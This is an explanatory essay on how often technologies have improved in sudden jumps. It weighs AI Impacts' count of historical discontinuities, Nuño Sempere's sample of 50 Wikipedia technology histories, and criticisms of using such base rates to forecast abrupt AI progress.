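# Can past technological jumps be counted? Selection effects and robustness in discontinuity base rates

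## What a count of technological jumps is and how it is made

A discontinuity base rate is an estimate of how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. To make one, researchers gather historical performance records, such as the longest bridge span in the world by year, and count how many show a jump far above the earlier trend. The best-known count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence. The investigation, which ranges from the Egyptian pyramids to chess programs, began in 2015 and was mostly finished in April 2020. It found a large and clear jump in 12 of the 38 records it examined, or 32%. Researchers disagree about how useful that percentage is, largely because AI Impacts sought out records in which a jump seemed likely.

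### Why anyone counts jumps

A disagreement about AI motivated the count. Some people expect AI to improve gradually to human ability and beyond, while others expect a single advance to improve it greatly at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability) links a jump to two outcomes: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and one deployment of one system mattering more than all the others. Both arguably require a large jump, so the case for preparing for them depends on the case for expecting one. The likelihood of a jump also affects which research is useful. Asking when present trends will reach human level makes sense if progress is smooth, but otherwise it may be more useful to study how to get warning of a jump and prepare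 for it.

AI Impacts planned to search the history of other technologies for abrupt advances and use what it found to judge whether AI might make one too. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* (2015), which helped to fund the project, describes this plan in its list of grants. The frequency of past jumps would serve as a starting probability, which researchers could then raise or lower using evidence specific to AI.

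In August 2015 the AI Impacts project knew of two good examples of technological jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. It offered members of the public between $50 and $500 for each further good example (AI Impacts, 2015). Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* passed the offer on to readers of Discover magazine. Some years later the project had verified about five jumps of more than ten years and still described the base rate for all technologies as extremely low. By April 2020 it had 63 events on its list.

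Katja Grace, one of the project's main researchers, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed. Then the team received better suggestions and also came across jumps in places where it was not particularly looking for them. More systematic measurement added many others that nobody would notice by looking at a graph. The list therefore grew partly because of search effort and method, and a longer search might have lengthened it again.

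### Trends, discontinuities and events

A *trend* is one performance metric followed over time. A single area of technology can have several trends. For tall structures, AI Impacts followed the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure still in existence and the tallest building.

A *discontinuity*, or jump, is a new data point at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts calls it *moderate* if it represents between 10 and 100 years of progress, and *large* if it represents 100 years or more. The ten-year minimum excludes a 2007 rise in the rating of the best chess program, representing a little over five years of progress, which AI Impacts had earlier described as a discontinuity. Its final count includes no discontinuities in the chess ratings.

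AI Impacts also excluded first appearances and looked only for jumps in progress that was already under way. When a factory builds the first scooter of a new model, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. Every metric that begins at zero has a jump like this.

An *event* is the invention or achievement behind a jump. One event can cause jumps in several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, broke the speed records for carrying passengers and for carrying military payloads across the ocean, so it counts as one event and two discontinuities. Grace considers the number of events the more interesting total, because anyone can increase the number of discontinuities by defining more similar trends. She thinks the number of discontinuities means more as a fraction of the trends examined.

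### From a suggestion to a number

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019, after the team had tried to make several years of uneven practice more consistent. The team started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. These came from friends and readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, the bounty, and Google Images searches for abrupt-looking graphs. Some suggestions named a technology (the Burj Khalifa) and others a trend (building heights). When the team wrote up its method, about fifty of the suggestions were still unexamined or only partly examined.

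For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers looked for a metric and data at the same time. For example, Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for pulling the seeds out of cotton, might have improved the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries to workers. The choice usually depended on which metric they could find data for. They dropped many suggestions at this stage because they couldn't find enough data.

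The researchers then assembled the record from existing datasets and from others they built using whatever sources they could find online. Where a source gave a range, they entered the value they were sure of, so a record of "10 to 12" went in as 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they entered 2015. A low entry for one record makes the next record look like a bigger advance, and AI Impacts sometimes added a note where the higher figure would have changed the result.

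AI Impacts next estimated the *prior rate*, which is how fast the metric had been improving before the new point. The team took the average progress between two earlier data points, usually assuming that the metric improved by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. A researcher judged which earlier points to use and which trend shape fitted them. A point with fewer than two predecessors has no prior rate, and AI Impacts usually did not assess it.

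With a prior rate in hand, the size of a jump is simple arithmetic. For a trend that grows by a constant amount each year:

> size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ prior rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives an example with invented numbers. The last data point, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and the metric had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which at 2 units a year is 100 years of progress. Five years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Put differently, the old trend would have stood at 610 units by now and would have needed another 95 years to get to 800. That makes it a moderate discontinuity, just short of a large one. Had the prior rate been 1 unit a year, the same advance would have measured 195 years. (For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the calculation is the same with logarithms in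 place of the raw values.)

A real case gives a similar result. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and the record for that temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until the mid-1980s. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised the record from around 30 kelvin to around 90. At the old rate, that 60-kelvin gain would have taken about 146 years, but it came roughly one year after the previous record. AI Impacts puts the jump at 140 years.

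Subtracting the elapsed years keeps delayed progress out of the count. If a metric does not improve for a century and then gains all the improvement expected over that century in one step, the formula gives zero.

In the last step, a researcher looked at each discontinuity and decided whether it was a clear departure from a well-formed earlier trend. AI Impacts calls those that passed *robust*. A jump of 100 years means little if the earlier record is so thin or erratic that almost any next value would have been unsurprising. AI Impacts' series on book production has one data point every fifty or hundred years, so a point will sometimes land a century ahead of the best guess by chance. The sparse records for cotton gins before Whitney's contain two apparent jumps of more than a thousand years each, in 1747 and 1788, which may appear only because the team had never heard of other machines.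 Size alone did not make a jump robust. Argon flashes, an artificial light source of 1943, were about a thousand years ahead of the record for light intensity, but Grace judged that jump not robust.

Grace made these judgements herself, without a formula, and they greatly reduced the count. She accepted 20 of the 88 discontinuities that the arithmetic produced, and 14 of the 39 large ones. She expected that more careful checking might change the list of events behind those 14 by one or two items, and wrote that a gain or loss of more than three would surprise her.

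### The result

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas.

| | All discontinuities | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

The ten events behind the large robust jumps are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt (about 2650 BC), the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), the Paris Gun that Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge in New York, the first nuclear weapons (1945), the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) and the superconductor of 1987.

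Ten events yield 14 discontinuities because three of them broke more than one record. The pyramid counts three times, in three of the four trends for structure height. The Great Eastern counts twice, for its cargo capacity and for the weight of water it displaced, and the 1919 flight also counts twice. The 14 discontinuities fall in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), because the two telegraph cables are both in the trend for message speed, and the flight and the missile are both in the trend for military payloads.

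In antiquity the three height trends consist of the same structures, so one building, the pyramid, accounts for a quarter of the trends with a large robust jump. Counting areas instead of trends would change the headline figure to 43%, since 9 of the 21 areas contain a large robust jump.

Eighteen of the 38 trends contained no discontinuity of any kind, including several for technologies regarded as revolutionary. Penicillin produced no abrupt fall in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. The amount of information that communication lines could carry, and how far they could carry it, grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015. Neither AI trend contained a jump. Chess ratings climbed steadily, and AlexNet, the neural network that became widely known in 2012 for labelling photographs, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, for which the record was very short.

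### From a tally to a starting probability

A *base rate* is the share of cases in a defined group, the *reference class*, that have some feature. Econlib's *outside first* (2015) borrows an example from the forecasting book *Superforecasting*, in which someone who knows a good deal about the Renzetti family has to guess whether they own a pet. A skilled forecaster first looks up the base rate for the reference class of American households, about 62% of which own a pet, and then adjusts that figure up or down using what they know about the Renzettis. *Wanna Bet?* (Otto and Lee, 2026) describes the same routine for work projects, which is to find similar past cases and ask how often they succeeded.

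Some philosophers go further and identify probability with such shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this view finite frequentism. It holds that the probability of a feature in a finite reference class is the proportion of the class that has it. A forecaster can use base rates without accepting this view, but needs a reason to think that the figure for the class holds for the new case.

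The 62% rate of pet ownership applies to the Renzettis because they are an American household and it describes American households in general. A poll of only customers leaving pet shops would have produced a higher number, which would have been a poor guide to the Renzettis. AI Impacts' count covers 38 trends that somebody thought might contain a jump and for which the team could find data. They include three overlapping records of tall structures and three of speed across the Atlantic, and no one has drawn up the full list of technological trends from which they might be a sample. People disagree about whether anyone can infer from 32%, or from any figure like it, how likely a jump is in a trend that nobody has looked at.

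## First view: a biased count still sets a useful ceiling

For its count of technological jumps, AI Impacts picked trends that it thought might contain large ones. It therefore treats its results as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump, not as an estimate of how often arbitrary trends do. The same reasoning applies to a poll of customers leaving pet shops, which would exaggerate how many households own a pet. If only a third of those customers owned one, the poll would not give the national rate, but it would be reasonable to conclude that fewer than a third of all households have a pet.

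The argument depends on how hard the team looked for large jumps. AI Impacts describes its set of trends as probably "heavily skewed" towards them, and says the aim was to learn roughly how easy they are to find. Even with a public bounty for suggestions, 26 of the 38 trends had no large robust jump. If trends that look likely to jump do so about a third of the time, trends in general should do so less often.

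Several of the disappointing cases were famous inventions. Someone suggested breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear of the barrel, but other guns of the period seem to have fired about as fast. American cotton production grew as steeply before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other ways of cleaning cotton for at least sixty years. Syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. According to Grace, penicillin doesn't appear to have been much more effective than the previous drug for patients who took it, although it was far less unpleasant.

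A ceiling of 32% is evidence against the view that technologies usually improve by sudden jumps, but it doesn't help decide whether the rate is 2% or 20%.

### How the estimate rose

Before the 2020 results, AI Impacts used a much lower estimate, based on about five verified jumps and several other likely ones. It used this estimate to answer arguments that AI would jump. When the proposed cause was common among technologies, AI Impacts replied that if it really produced jumps, they would be common too. For example, one proposed cause was that an AI system would be expensive to develop and cheap to copy, but the same is true of almost every product.

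AI Impacts gave a similar answer to an argument about uneven skills. The argument is that a new kind of machine may have to reach a minimum standard in every respect before it can replace the old kind, and by then it may be far better in some respects. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be much better than a person at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that one type of system often replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, most replacements don't cause one.

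The 2020 results weakened that answer, because Grace found this process behind the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes could not compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, and meanwhile their speed rose faster than that of ships. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. By 1919, when an aeroplane had the range, it averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liners. The first intercontinental missile beat aircraft in much the same way. Two of the ten events behind the large robust jumps therefore fit an explanation that AI Impacts had earlier discounted because jumps were rare.

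Grace changed her mind in 2020 partly because she reconsidered the failed searches. She had treated them as a sign that there were few jumps to find, which follows only if the search would have found any that existed. She came to think the targeted search had not been very effective.

Her other reason was that more systematic measurement had found many jumps that are not robust. For 48 of the 63 events on the final list, the trend was so unclear that the departure from it was not clearly remarkable. Grace was unsure how much these cases matter. They do not affect the 32%, which includes only large robust jumps.

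An earlier summary by AI Impacts gave lower totals than the final one:

| | Earlier summary | Final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one discontinuity | 17 | 20 |
| Trends with at least one large discontinuity | 13 | 15 |
| Discontinuities | 68 | 88 |
| Large discontinuities | 37 | 39 |

The difference most likely arose because the team was still adding trends. Grace wrote in April 2020 that the team had recently finished expanding the investigation to 37 trends, one short of the final number. Recalculation may also have contributed. AI Impacts (2019) first published its written method in June of that year, while it was trying to make the case studies more consistent, and Grace had corrected enough errors to be sure that others remained.

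Eighteen of the 20 extra discontinuities are moderate. A single area can supply that many, since the two trends for the size of Royal Navy ships contain 17 moderate discontinuities between them. The rise in the total does not by itself threaten the ceiling, because adding a trend also adds to the number by which the jumps are divided. (The 17 in the first row is the number of trends that jumped, so dividing it by 38 would not give the earlier share.)

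### Why heavily funded fields should jump less

In a series of written debates in 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect few jumps. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is likely to advance abruptly. Christiano argued that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches. Making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and the more people have already searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better. One small group with one new idea will therefore rarely advance a large field very far. Christiano saw this as a strong regularity in the history of technology, and argued that most progress is gradual on most measures where there is a lot of spending and impact.

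He then used the base rate to test the reasons people give for expecting a leap in AI. These reasons often apply equally well to fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If they were good, leaps should be common in those fields too. He accepted that some technologies are exceptions. He thought people could have made excellent arguments for treating nuclear weapons as one, but he had not seen such an argument for AI.

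Christiano's account allows for new technologies that do not grow out of the ones before them. A new approach is usually worse than the established one at first and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may pay attention to it until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field people usually start investing heavily well before then, so an observer can follow the progress of both approaches as continuous curves and estimate when they will cross.

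Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, put more weight on whether anyone had been trying to improve the metric. Effort uses up the easy improvements, so large ones are more likely to remain where there has been little effort. He thought this partly explained the printing press, which he counted as a genuine jump. He estimated that people at the time were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with some 25,000 person-years of labour, and presumably putting far less labour into improving the process. He was not surprised that petroleum use might jump, since nobody had been trying to maximise it. He would have been more interested in a jump in people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances.

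Shah also responded to the doubt that one field can tell us about another. He argued that if, across a great many fields, discoveries very rarely have an immediate impact, there is probably some reason for this, even if nobody knows what it is, and the same reason may hold in the next field. He still adjusted for AI, lowering a 24% rate from a different sample to well under 5% for a jump around the time AI reaches human level.

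Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the same debates, said that if he gave a sudden leap in AI more than a 5% chance because the story was plausible, he did not see how he could avoid giving the same chance to countless start-ups that say they are about to transform their industries. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with ambitious plans for physical technologies, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to achieving those plans.

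AI Impacts' data give this argument some support. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they match the purpose of the work. A "product feature" is a desirable characteristic such as ship size, while a "product performance proxy" is closer to what people want from a product, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 product features (69%) and in none of the six performance proxies.

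Designers can often improve a single feature a great deal by sacrificing others. The Great Eastern seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but according to Grace it apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles into the air, roughly two and a half times as high as the previous record. Its payload was small and it could hit only a target as big as a city, but the Germans may have accepted this because they wanted to frighten Parisians. Shah would expect jumps in metrics like these.

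Six performance proxies are a small sample, however. Across all 38 trends, 39% had a large discontinuity, and at that rate six trends picked at random would include no large discontinuity about one time in twenty. The categories also describe what a metric measures, which is only loosely related to how much money and effort went into improving it. Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions the project had not yet answered.

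Christiano accepted that a little-noticed technology sometimes suddenly overtakes the best existing one, even at a task people care a lot about, but he thought such cases made up a minority of progress. In AI Impacts' trends, large robust jumps account for 14% of all progress on average, and for 38% in the trends with at least one such jump. Both shares are below half, even though they come from a set chosen to contain jumps.

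The Atlantic crossing is a harder case for Christiano. Liners had been getting faster for about eighty years, and the fastest in regular service held a title, the Blue Riband. Yet the flight of 1919 was 351 years ahead of the trend. He could reply that aeroplanes had also been improving gradually and publicly. Grace makes a similar point about missiles, that anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aircraft could have predicted a jump in the speed of weapons delivery once rockets could fly far enough. Some of the jumps in the count therefore need not have been surprises, and the share of trends with an unforeseeable jump must be lower than the share with a jump of any kind.

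### When the ceiling holds

The conclusion about pet owners would fail if many of the customers concealed their pets. If half of the owners said they had none, a result of one third would mean that two thirds of the customers owned a pet, and the rate for all households could easily be above a third. The count of technologies has the same weakness. Choosing trends that seem likely to jump makes the share too high, while missing jumps makes it too low. The two errors combine as follows:

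> observed share = share in all trends × over-selection × detection

*Over-selection* is how many times more common jumps are in the chosen trends than in trends generally. *Detection* is the fraction of the chosen trends with jumps that the team recognised as having them. The observed 32% is a ceiling only if over-selection multiplied by detection is at least 1.

Suppose the team recognised only half of the trends with a large robust jump. There would then be 24 such trends among the 38 instead of the 12 it found, and the true share would be 63%, twice the published figure. The published 32% would still be a ceiling for trends in general only if the chosen trends were at least twice as likely to jump as others. The table shows, under different assumptions, what share of all trends would need to have such a jump to produce the observed 32%.

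| Jumping trends recognised | No over-selection | Jumps 1.5 times as common in chosen trends | Twice as common | Three times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| Three quarters | 42% | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Half | 63% | 42% | 32% | 21% |

The ceiling fails wherever the table has a figure above 32%. Missing half of the individual jumps would have a smaller effect than the bottom row suggests, because a trend with two jumps counts as long as the team finds one of them. The difference is slight, since only two of the 12 trends have more than one large robust jump.

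The team could certainly have missed some discontinuities. AI Impacts warns that it investigated some trends for "fairly limited periods" and that these may contain more discontinuities than it found. The chess record runs from 1984 to 2018, and one of the records for optical fibre runs from 1975 to 2000. For image recognition, the team had only two years of earlier competition results to compare against. All three count as trends without a jump, although there was little time for one to occur. Leaving them out would raise the share only to 12 in 35, or 34%, while leaving out ten trends without jumps would raise it to 43%.

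AI Impacts seems to have been fairly satisfied with its search of the trends that did jump. Of the 20 trends with at least one discontinuity, it reports that 70% had several, or 78% if it counts only trends searched well enough to find more. Those percentages imply that it considered only two of the 20 inadequately searched.

Grace's strict test for robust jumps could not have excluded many trends either. Only 15 of the 38 trends have a large discontinuity, robust or not, so accepting all of them would raise the share to 39%. Also leaving out the three short records would raise it to 15 in 35, or 43%. The ceiling would still hold after both changes if jumps were about 1.4 times as common in the chosen trends as in others. Jumps missing from the historical record altogether are harder to allow for.

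Nobody has measured the over-selection. AI Impacts expects it to be large, and searching for abrupt-looking graphs would favour trends with jumps quite directly. But Grace revised her estimate partly because looking for jumps had not worked very well. If the team was bad at picking out jumpy trends, the ones it chose may not be much jumpier than the rest, which would make the ceiling less secure. If jumps were only 1.25 times as common in the chosen trends, the ceiling would fail if the team missed more than a fifth of the trends that jumped. Grace's impression that an invention's fame is only loosely connected with whether it caused a jump also suggests that the over-selection may be small. A set of trends chosen without regard to jumps would help to settle the matter, and in 2020 Grace listed what "a more random sample" would look like among her open questions.

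## Second view: a sample not chosen for jumps gives a real prior

Six months after Grace asked what a more random sample would look like, the forecaster Nuño Sempere put one together. For *Added techprior database* (2020), he took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of technology histories, ranging from aviation and the transistor to candle making and roller coasters, and recorded whether each had jumped. He wanted a *prior*, or starting probability. He thought earlier work, including some of his own, could not supply one because the researchers had gone looking for jumps.

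If nobody picked the technologies for their jumps, over-selection should be close to 1. The share that jumped is then an estimate of the rate itself rather than a ceiling on it.

### How Sempere judged the 50 technologies

Sempere read briefly about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 of the 50 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. The 18 include perpetual motion machines, which get a plain "no" because none of them work. He also rated the size of each actual or possible jump, and called 12 of them "big".

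He gave two reasons for preferring this method. The first is that Wikipedia's editors wrote the list for their own purposes and most likely weren't thinking about jumps, so they would not have favoured technologies that had them. He expected the result to be slightly unrepresentative but good enough.

Sempere's other reason was that reading lets a researcher include technologies that lack good figures, which AI Impacts could not do. He connected this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. He said, "I want a prior for all discontinuities, not only for the quantifiable ones". He accepted that his method was less rigorous and relied more on his own opinion.

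Six of his entries show how much the evidence varies:

| Technology | Jump? | Size | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Yes | Big | Two new processes, Bayer and Hall–Héroult, made the metal cheap |
| Rockets | Yes | Big | Several advances, including a nozzle that raised efficiency from 2% to 64% |
| Glass | Yes | Medium | Production became cheaper and faster with the Industrial Revolution |
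| Polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA) | Yes | Big | The technique was itself the jump |
| Transistor | Maybe | Big | Probably the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible |
| Chromatography (a way of separating mixtures) | Probably not | – | Any of the new types could have been a jump |

The entries for aluminium and rockets are persuasive because they name a specific cause and a checkable improvement. The entry for glass may be too cautious. Sempere, who had no numerical threshold for "big", rated the jump as medium. Yet the figures he copied out show that an automatic bottle-making machine introduced in 1905 cut the cost of making 144 bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents, at least a fifteenfold improvement.

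The other three are more doubtful. Polymerase chain reaction is a first appearance, and AI Impacts would have excluded it unless it improved on an existing trend. Sempere conceded that MOSFETs were worse than the older transistors for their first few years, although they later proved much easier to make small. He also noted that the field of chromatography was "pretty unknown to me".

He also counted rapid progress spread over several years. Radar went through a series of versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last, and he called it a big jump because generous state funding made the whole sequence so fast. Such a quick series of small steps might not count as a jump under AI Impacts' arithmetic. Petroleum, which he says "took off" from about 1850, looks more like a lasting increase in growth rate than a single jump in level.

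### Where 24% and 8% come from

The upper figure, 24%, is the 12 big jumps divided by the 50 technologies. For the lower one, Sempere assumed that a more thorough investigation would find one third of the 12 to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That leaves four technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10% when he used it. The range therefore reflects two definitions of a jump, not a margin of error. If the 50 technologies were a random sample, a count of 12 would be compatible with a true share of about 14% to 37%.

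He thought 8% was probably too low because, in his view, the robustness test removes many jumps that probably happened but have missing or ambiguous data. His example was the fall in book prices after the printing press reached Europe, which AI Impacts does not count as large and robust.

His one third is very close to AI Impacts' 32%, which he had just quoted. A member of the AI Impacts team, commenting on the result, explained why the two numbers can be multiplied. AI Impacts collected data only on suggestions that still looked promising after some quick research, and the 32% is the share of these strong candidates that turned out to have a large robust jump. Sempere's reading corresponds roughly to the quick research, except that he applied it to a list nobody had chosen for jumps. The two studies then measure successive steps:

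> share of technologies with a large robust jump = share that are strong candidates × share of strong candidates that pass
>
> 24% × 32% ≈ 8%

The second step requires a rate among likely-looking cases, so AI Impacts' count is useful to the second view despite how the team chose its trends. However, AI Impacts' figure for areas, 43%, is probably a better match for Sempere's technologies, and using it would raise the result from 8% to 10%.

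The calculation assumes that no technology outside the big group would pass, but the bottle machine is a reason to doubt this. If a third of the nine technologies with medium jumps also passed, the total would rise from four to seven, or 14%.

Sempere's spreadsheet also allows other counts:

| Counting rule | Technologies | Share of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any jump, including "maybe" | 32 | 64% |
| Any definite jump | 19 | 38% |
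| Big jumps, including "maybe" | 12 | 24% |
| Definite big jumps | 11 | 22% |
| Definite big jumps, excluding those at a technology's start | 8 | 16% |
| One third of the big jumps | 4 | 8% |

Leaving out the transistor, his only "maybe" among the big jumps, makes little difference to the figure. Excluding jumps at a technology's start removes three more: nuclear technology, spaceflight and polymerase chain reaction. That rule is slightly stricter than AI Impacts', which counted nuclear weapons because they broke an existing record for explosives. The figure depends far more on what counts as "big", and someone with a lower standard could report 38% from the same reading.

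Some of the 12 may also share a cause. The later version of the spreadsheet, *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (Sempere, 2020), gives a year for each big jump. It dates the jumps in radio and the transistor to 1957, and the big price cut Sempere describes for radio came when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. In AI Impacts' terms, one event could be behind both jumps. That would not make the share of technologies wrong, but the 12 would contain less independent evidence than 12 separate inventions.

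### The eight technologies in both studies

The member of AI Impacts also checked Sempere's verdicts against the team's own. Eight of his 50 technologies were ones that AI Impacts had investigated. He had called seven of them big and the eighth a medium "maybe". AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, and all three were large and robust. Leaving out the "maybe" gives three out of seven, or 43%, a little better than the third that Sempere had assumed. (The commenter also thought that broad headings such as robotics had more room for a jump somewhere inside them, which would make the rate for a narrower technology lower.)

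Sempere replied that eight was a small number. If each technology had a 32% chance of a jump, the chance of finding exactly three in eight would be

> 56 × 0.32³ × 0.68⁵ ≈ 27%

where 56 is the number of ways to choose three technologies out of eight. The chance of exactly two is 28%. He concluded that three out of eight suggested he was roughly right, and that there was no reason to worry about the difference.

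A result of three is unsurprising under many other rates too:

| True rate of jumps | Chance of exactly three in eight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 32% | 27% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 70% | 5% |

At the 95% confidence level, three in eight is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. For the seven technologies in the big group, the range is about 10% to 82%. Multiplying these rates by Sempere's 24% would put the share of all technologies with a large robust jump between 2% and 20%.

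Sempere was also partly comparing AI Impacts' 32% with itself, because its investigations of these technologies contributed to that figure. More cases of the same kind would not fix this. The overlap also can't show whether 24% of technologies are strong candidates, since AI Impacts chose the eight because they looked promising. It does show that a quick reading and a measurement often disagree. AI Impacts found no jump in four of the seven technologies that Sempere called big.

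Even where the studies agree on a technology, they may mean different jumps. Of the ten events with large robust jumps in AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), a list that the project updated until December 2020, three belong naturally under headings in Sempere's sample:

| Technology | Sempere's first big jump | AI Impacts' large robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1902, the Wright brothers | 1919, non-stop flight across the Atlantic |
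| Rockets | 1888, after which he also mentions the German V2 | 1957, intercontinental missile |
| Nuclear | 1945, first nuclear weapon | 1945, first nuclear weapons |

Only the nuclear jump is the same in both. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was too slow to count as a jump in AI Impacts' trend for crossing the Atlantic. The other seven events have no heading in Sempere's sample.

### Biases in the list and in the judge

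Sempere noted that Wikipedia's editors may have distorted his sample by writing about the technologies that came to mind most easily and by favouring the English-speaking world. His entry for wind power mentions a related bias against old technologies from outside Europe whose descriptions are unclear. Of his 12 big jumps, all but printing in Europe date from 1850 or later. That may be because jumps really have become more frequent since the Industrial Revolution, but recent Western inventions are also much easier to read about.

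He said less about why a technology has a history page. Somebody must have thought it mattered, and a sudden improvement can make a technology matter. If technologies with a big jump were twice as likely as others to get a page, a 24% share of big jumps among the pages would correspond to 14% among all technologies. If they were five times as likely, it would correspond to only 6%.

The editors do not seem to have been very selective, since the sample includes the portable gas stove and the oscilloscope. Grace's impression that fame is only loosely connected with jumps also suggests that the bias is modest. The bias matters less when forecasting an important technology, because a sample of important technologies is then closer to the right reference class.

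Sempere worried more about his own bias. He suspected that his interest in technological jumps would lead him to see too many of them. In a reply to a critic, he added that if he had instead explained away real jumps as gradual progress, his 24% would be a lower bound.

The spreadsheet has some signs of that opposite error. Sempere says he is unfamiliar with chromatography, bladed weapons and automation, and particularly unsure about the oscilloscope. The spreadsheet lists no big jump for any of the four, and three are in the "probably not" group. For both chromatography and the oscilloscope, he says any of several advances could have been a jump. Someone who has read one article about a subject may not recognise a sudden improvement in it, which would make the count too low.

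Quick reading can also produce a wrong explanation even when the verdict is right. Sempere attributed the jump in European printing to methods developed in China for a much more difficult script. Another commenter later objected that Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact. Gutenberg's way of mass-producing metal type had no Chinese precedent, and Europe already had cheap paper from water-powered mills. Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong. Printing may still have jumped, but the correction shows that some of the entries were checked very little.

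### What a second rater would add

Sempere suggested diluting his own bias by pooling many people's assessments. The member of AI Impacts liked the idea of several people doing similar investigations to see whether their results agreed, and also proposed checking a few entries in detail.

Suppose that a second person rated the same 50 technologies without seeing Sempere's verdicts, also called 12 of them big, and chose eight of the same ones. The two raters would agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%. That sounds impressive, but two people handing out 12 "big" labels at random would agree on about 64%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

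> (84 − 64) ÷ (100 − 64) ≈ 0.56

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. In this example, the share of technologies with a big jump would be 16% if both raters had to agree and 32% if one vote were enough. With both sets of verdicts, a forecaster could see how much the 24% depends on who did the reading, which a single set can't show.

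A rater with no special interest in jumps would best test Sempere's worry about his own bias. A rater who knew the fields well could find jumps he had missed. Neither could fix problems with the choice of technologies, and if both raters relied on the same Wikipedia articles, they would share any errors in them.

Nobody seems to have done such a replication. The closest thing is a discussion in which Sempere reposted his table and Rohin Shah commented on each of the 12 big jumps. Shah thought 24% was "pretty reasonable" for a big jump at some point in a field's history, though he disputed several of the cases. But he could see Sempere's verdicts, and he said he knew very little about most of the areas and had not read most of the Wikipedia pages.

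## Third view: no such count can serve as a prior

A second rater would be worth having only if jumps are worth counting. The first commenter on Sempere's results thought they weren't, calling the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress nearly useless for thinking about the risks of AI, or about technology and economics in general. Other critics accept the distinction but doubt that we can learn about a very different new technology from old ones. An older problem, from the philosophy of probability, is that any new case belongs to many classes with different base rates.

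### The idea of a jump is too elastic

The commenter objected that, in hindsight, someone who searches enough archives and compares enough variables can usually find a quantity that was rising steadily before a famous breakthrough. The same method would classify the Industrial Revolution as continuous, and the coronavirus pandemic too, because the number of cases followed a smooth curve. A few specialists may have watched some number climb for weeks or years without knowing where it would lead. The commenter did not see how a smooth graph of that number, drawn later by a third party, helps anyone.

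Whether growth in world output counts as discontinuous depends on the definition. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that the last 10,000 years of output fit a single accelerating curve, so growth could be called continuous. On a scale of millennia, however, the Industrial Revolution was sudden. The essay settles on describing the growth as "continuous, but fast".

Yudkowsky made a related point about the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago. A reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before one that could. He thought that claims of gradual progress are often true in this sense, which is not what the people making them had imagined.

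Someone who can choose the metric afterwards can usually support either the conclusion that a technology jumped or the conclusion that it didn't. Suppose a technology can be measured in five independent ways, each with a 30% chance of showing a jump. The chance that at least one shows a jump is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that at least one shows no jump is 1 − 0.3⁵, or more than 99%.

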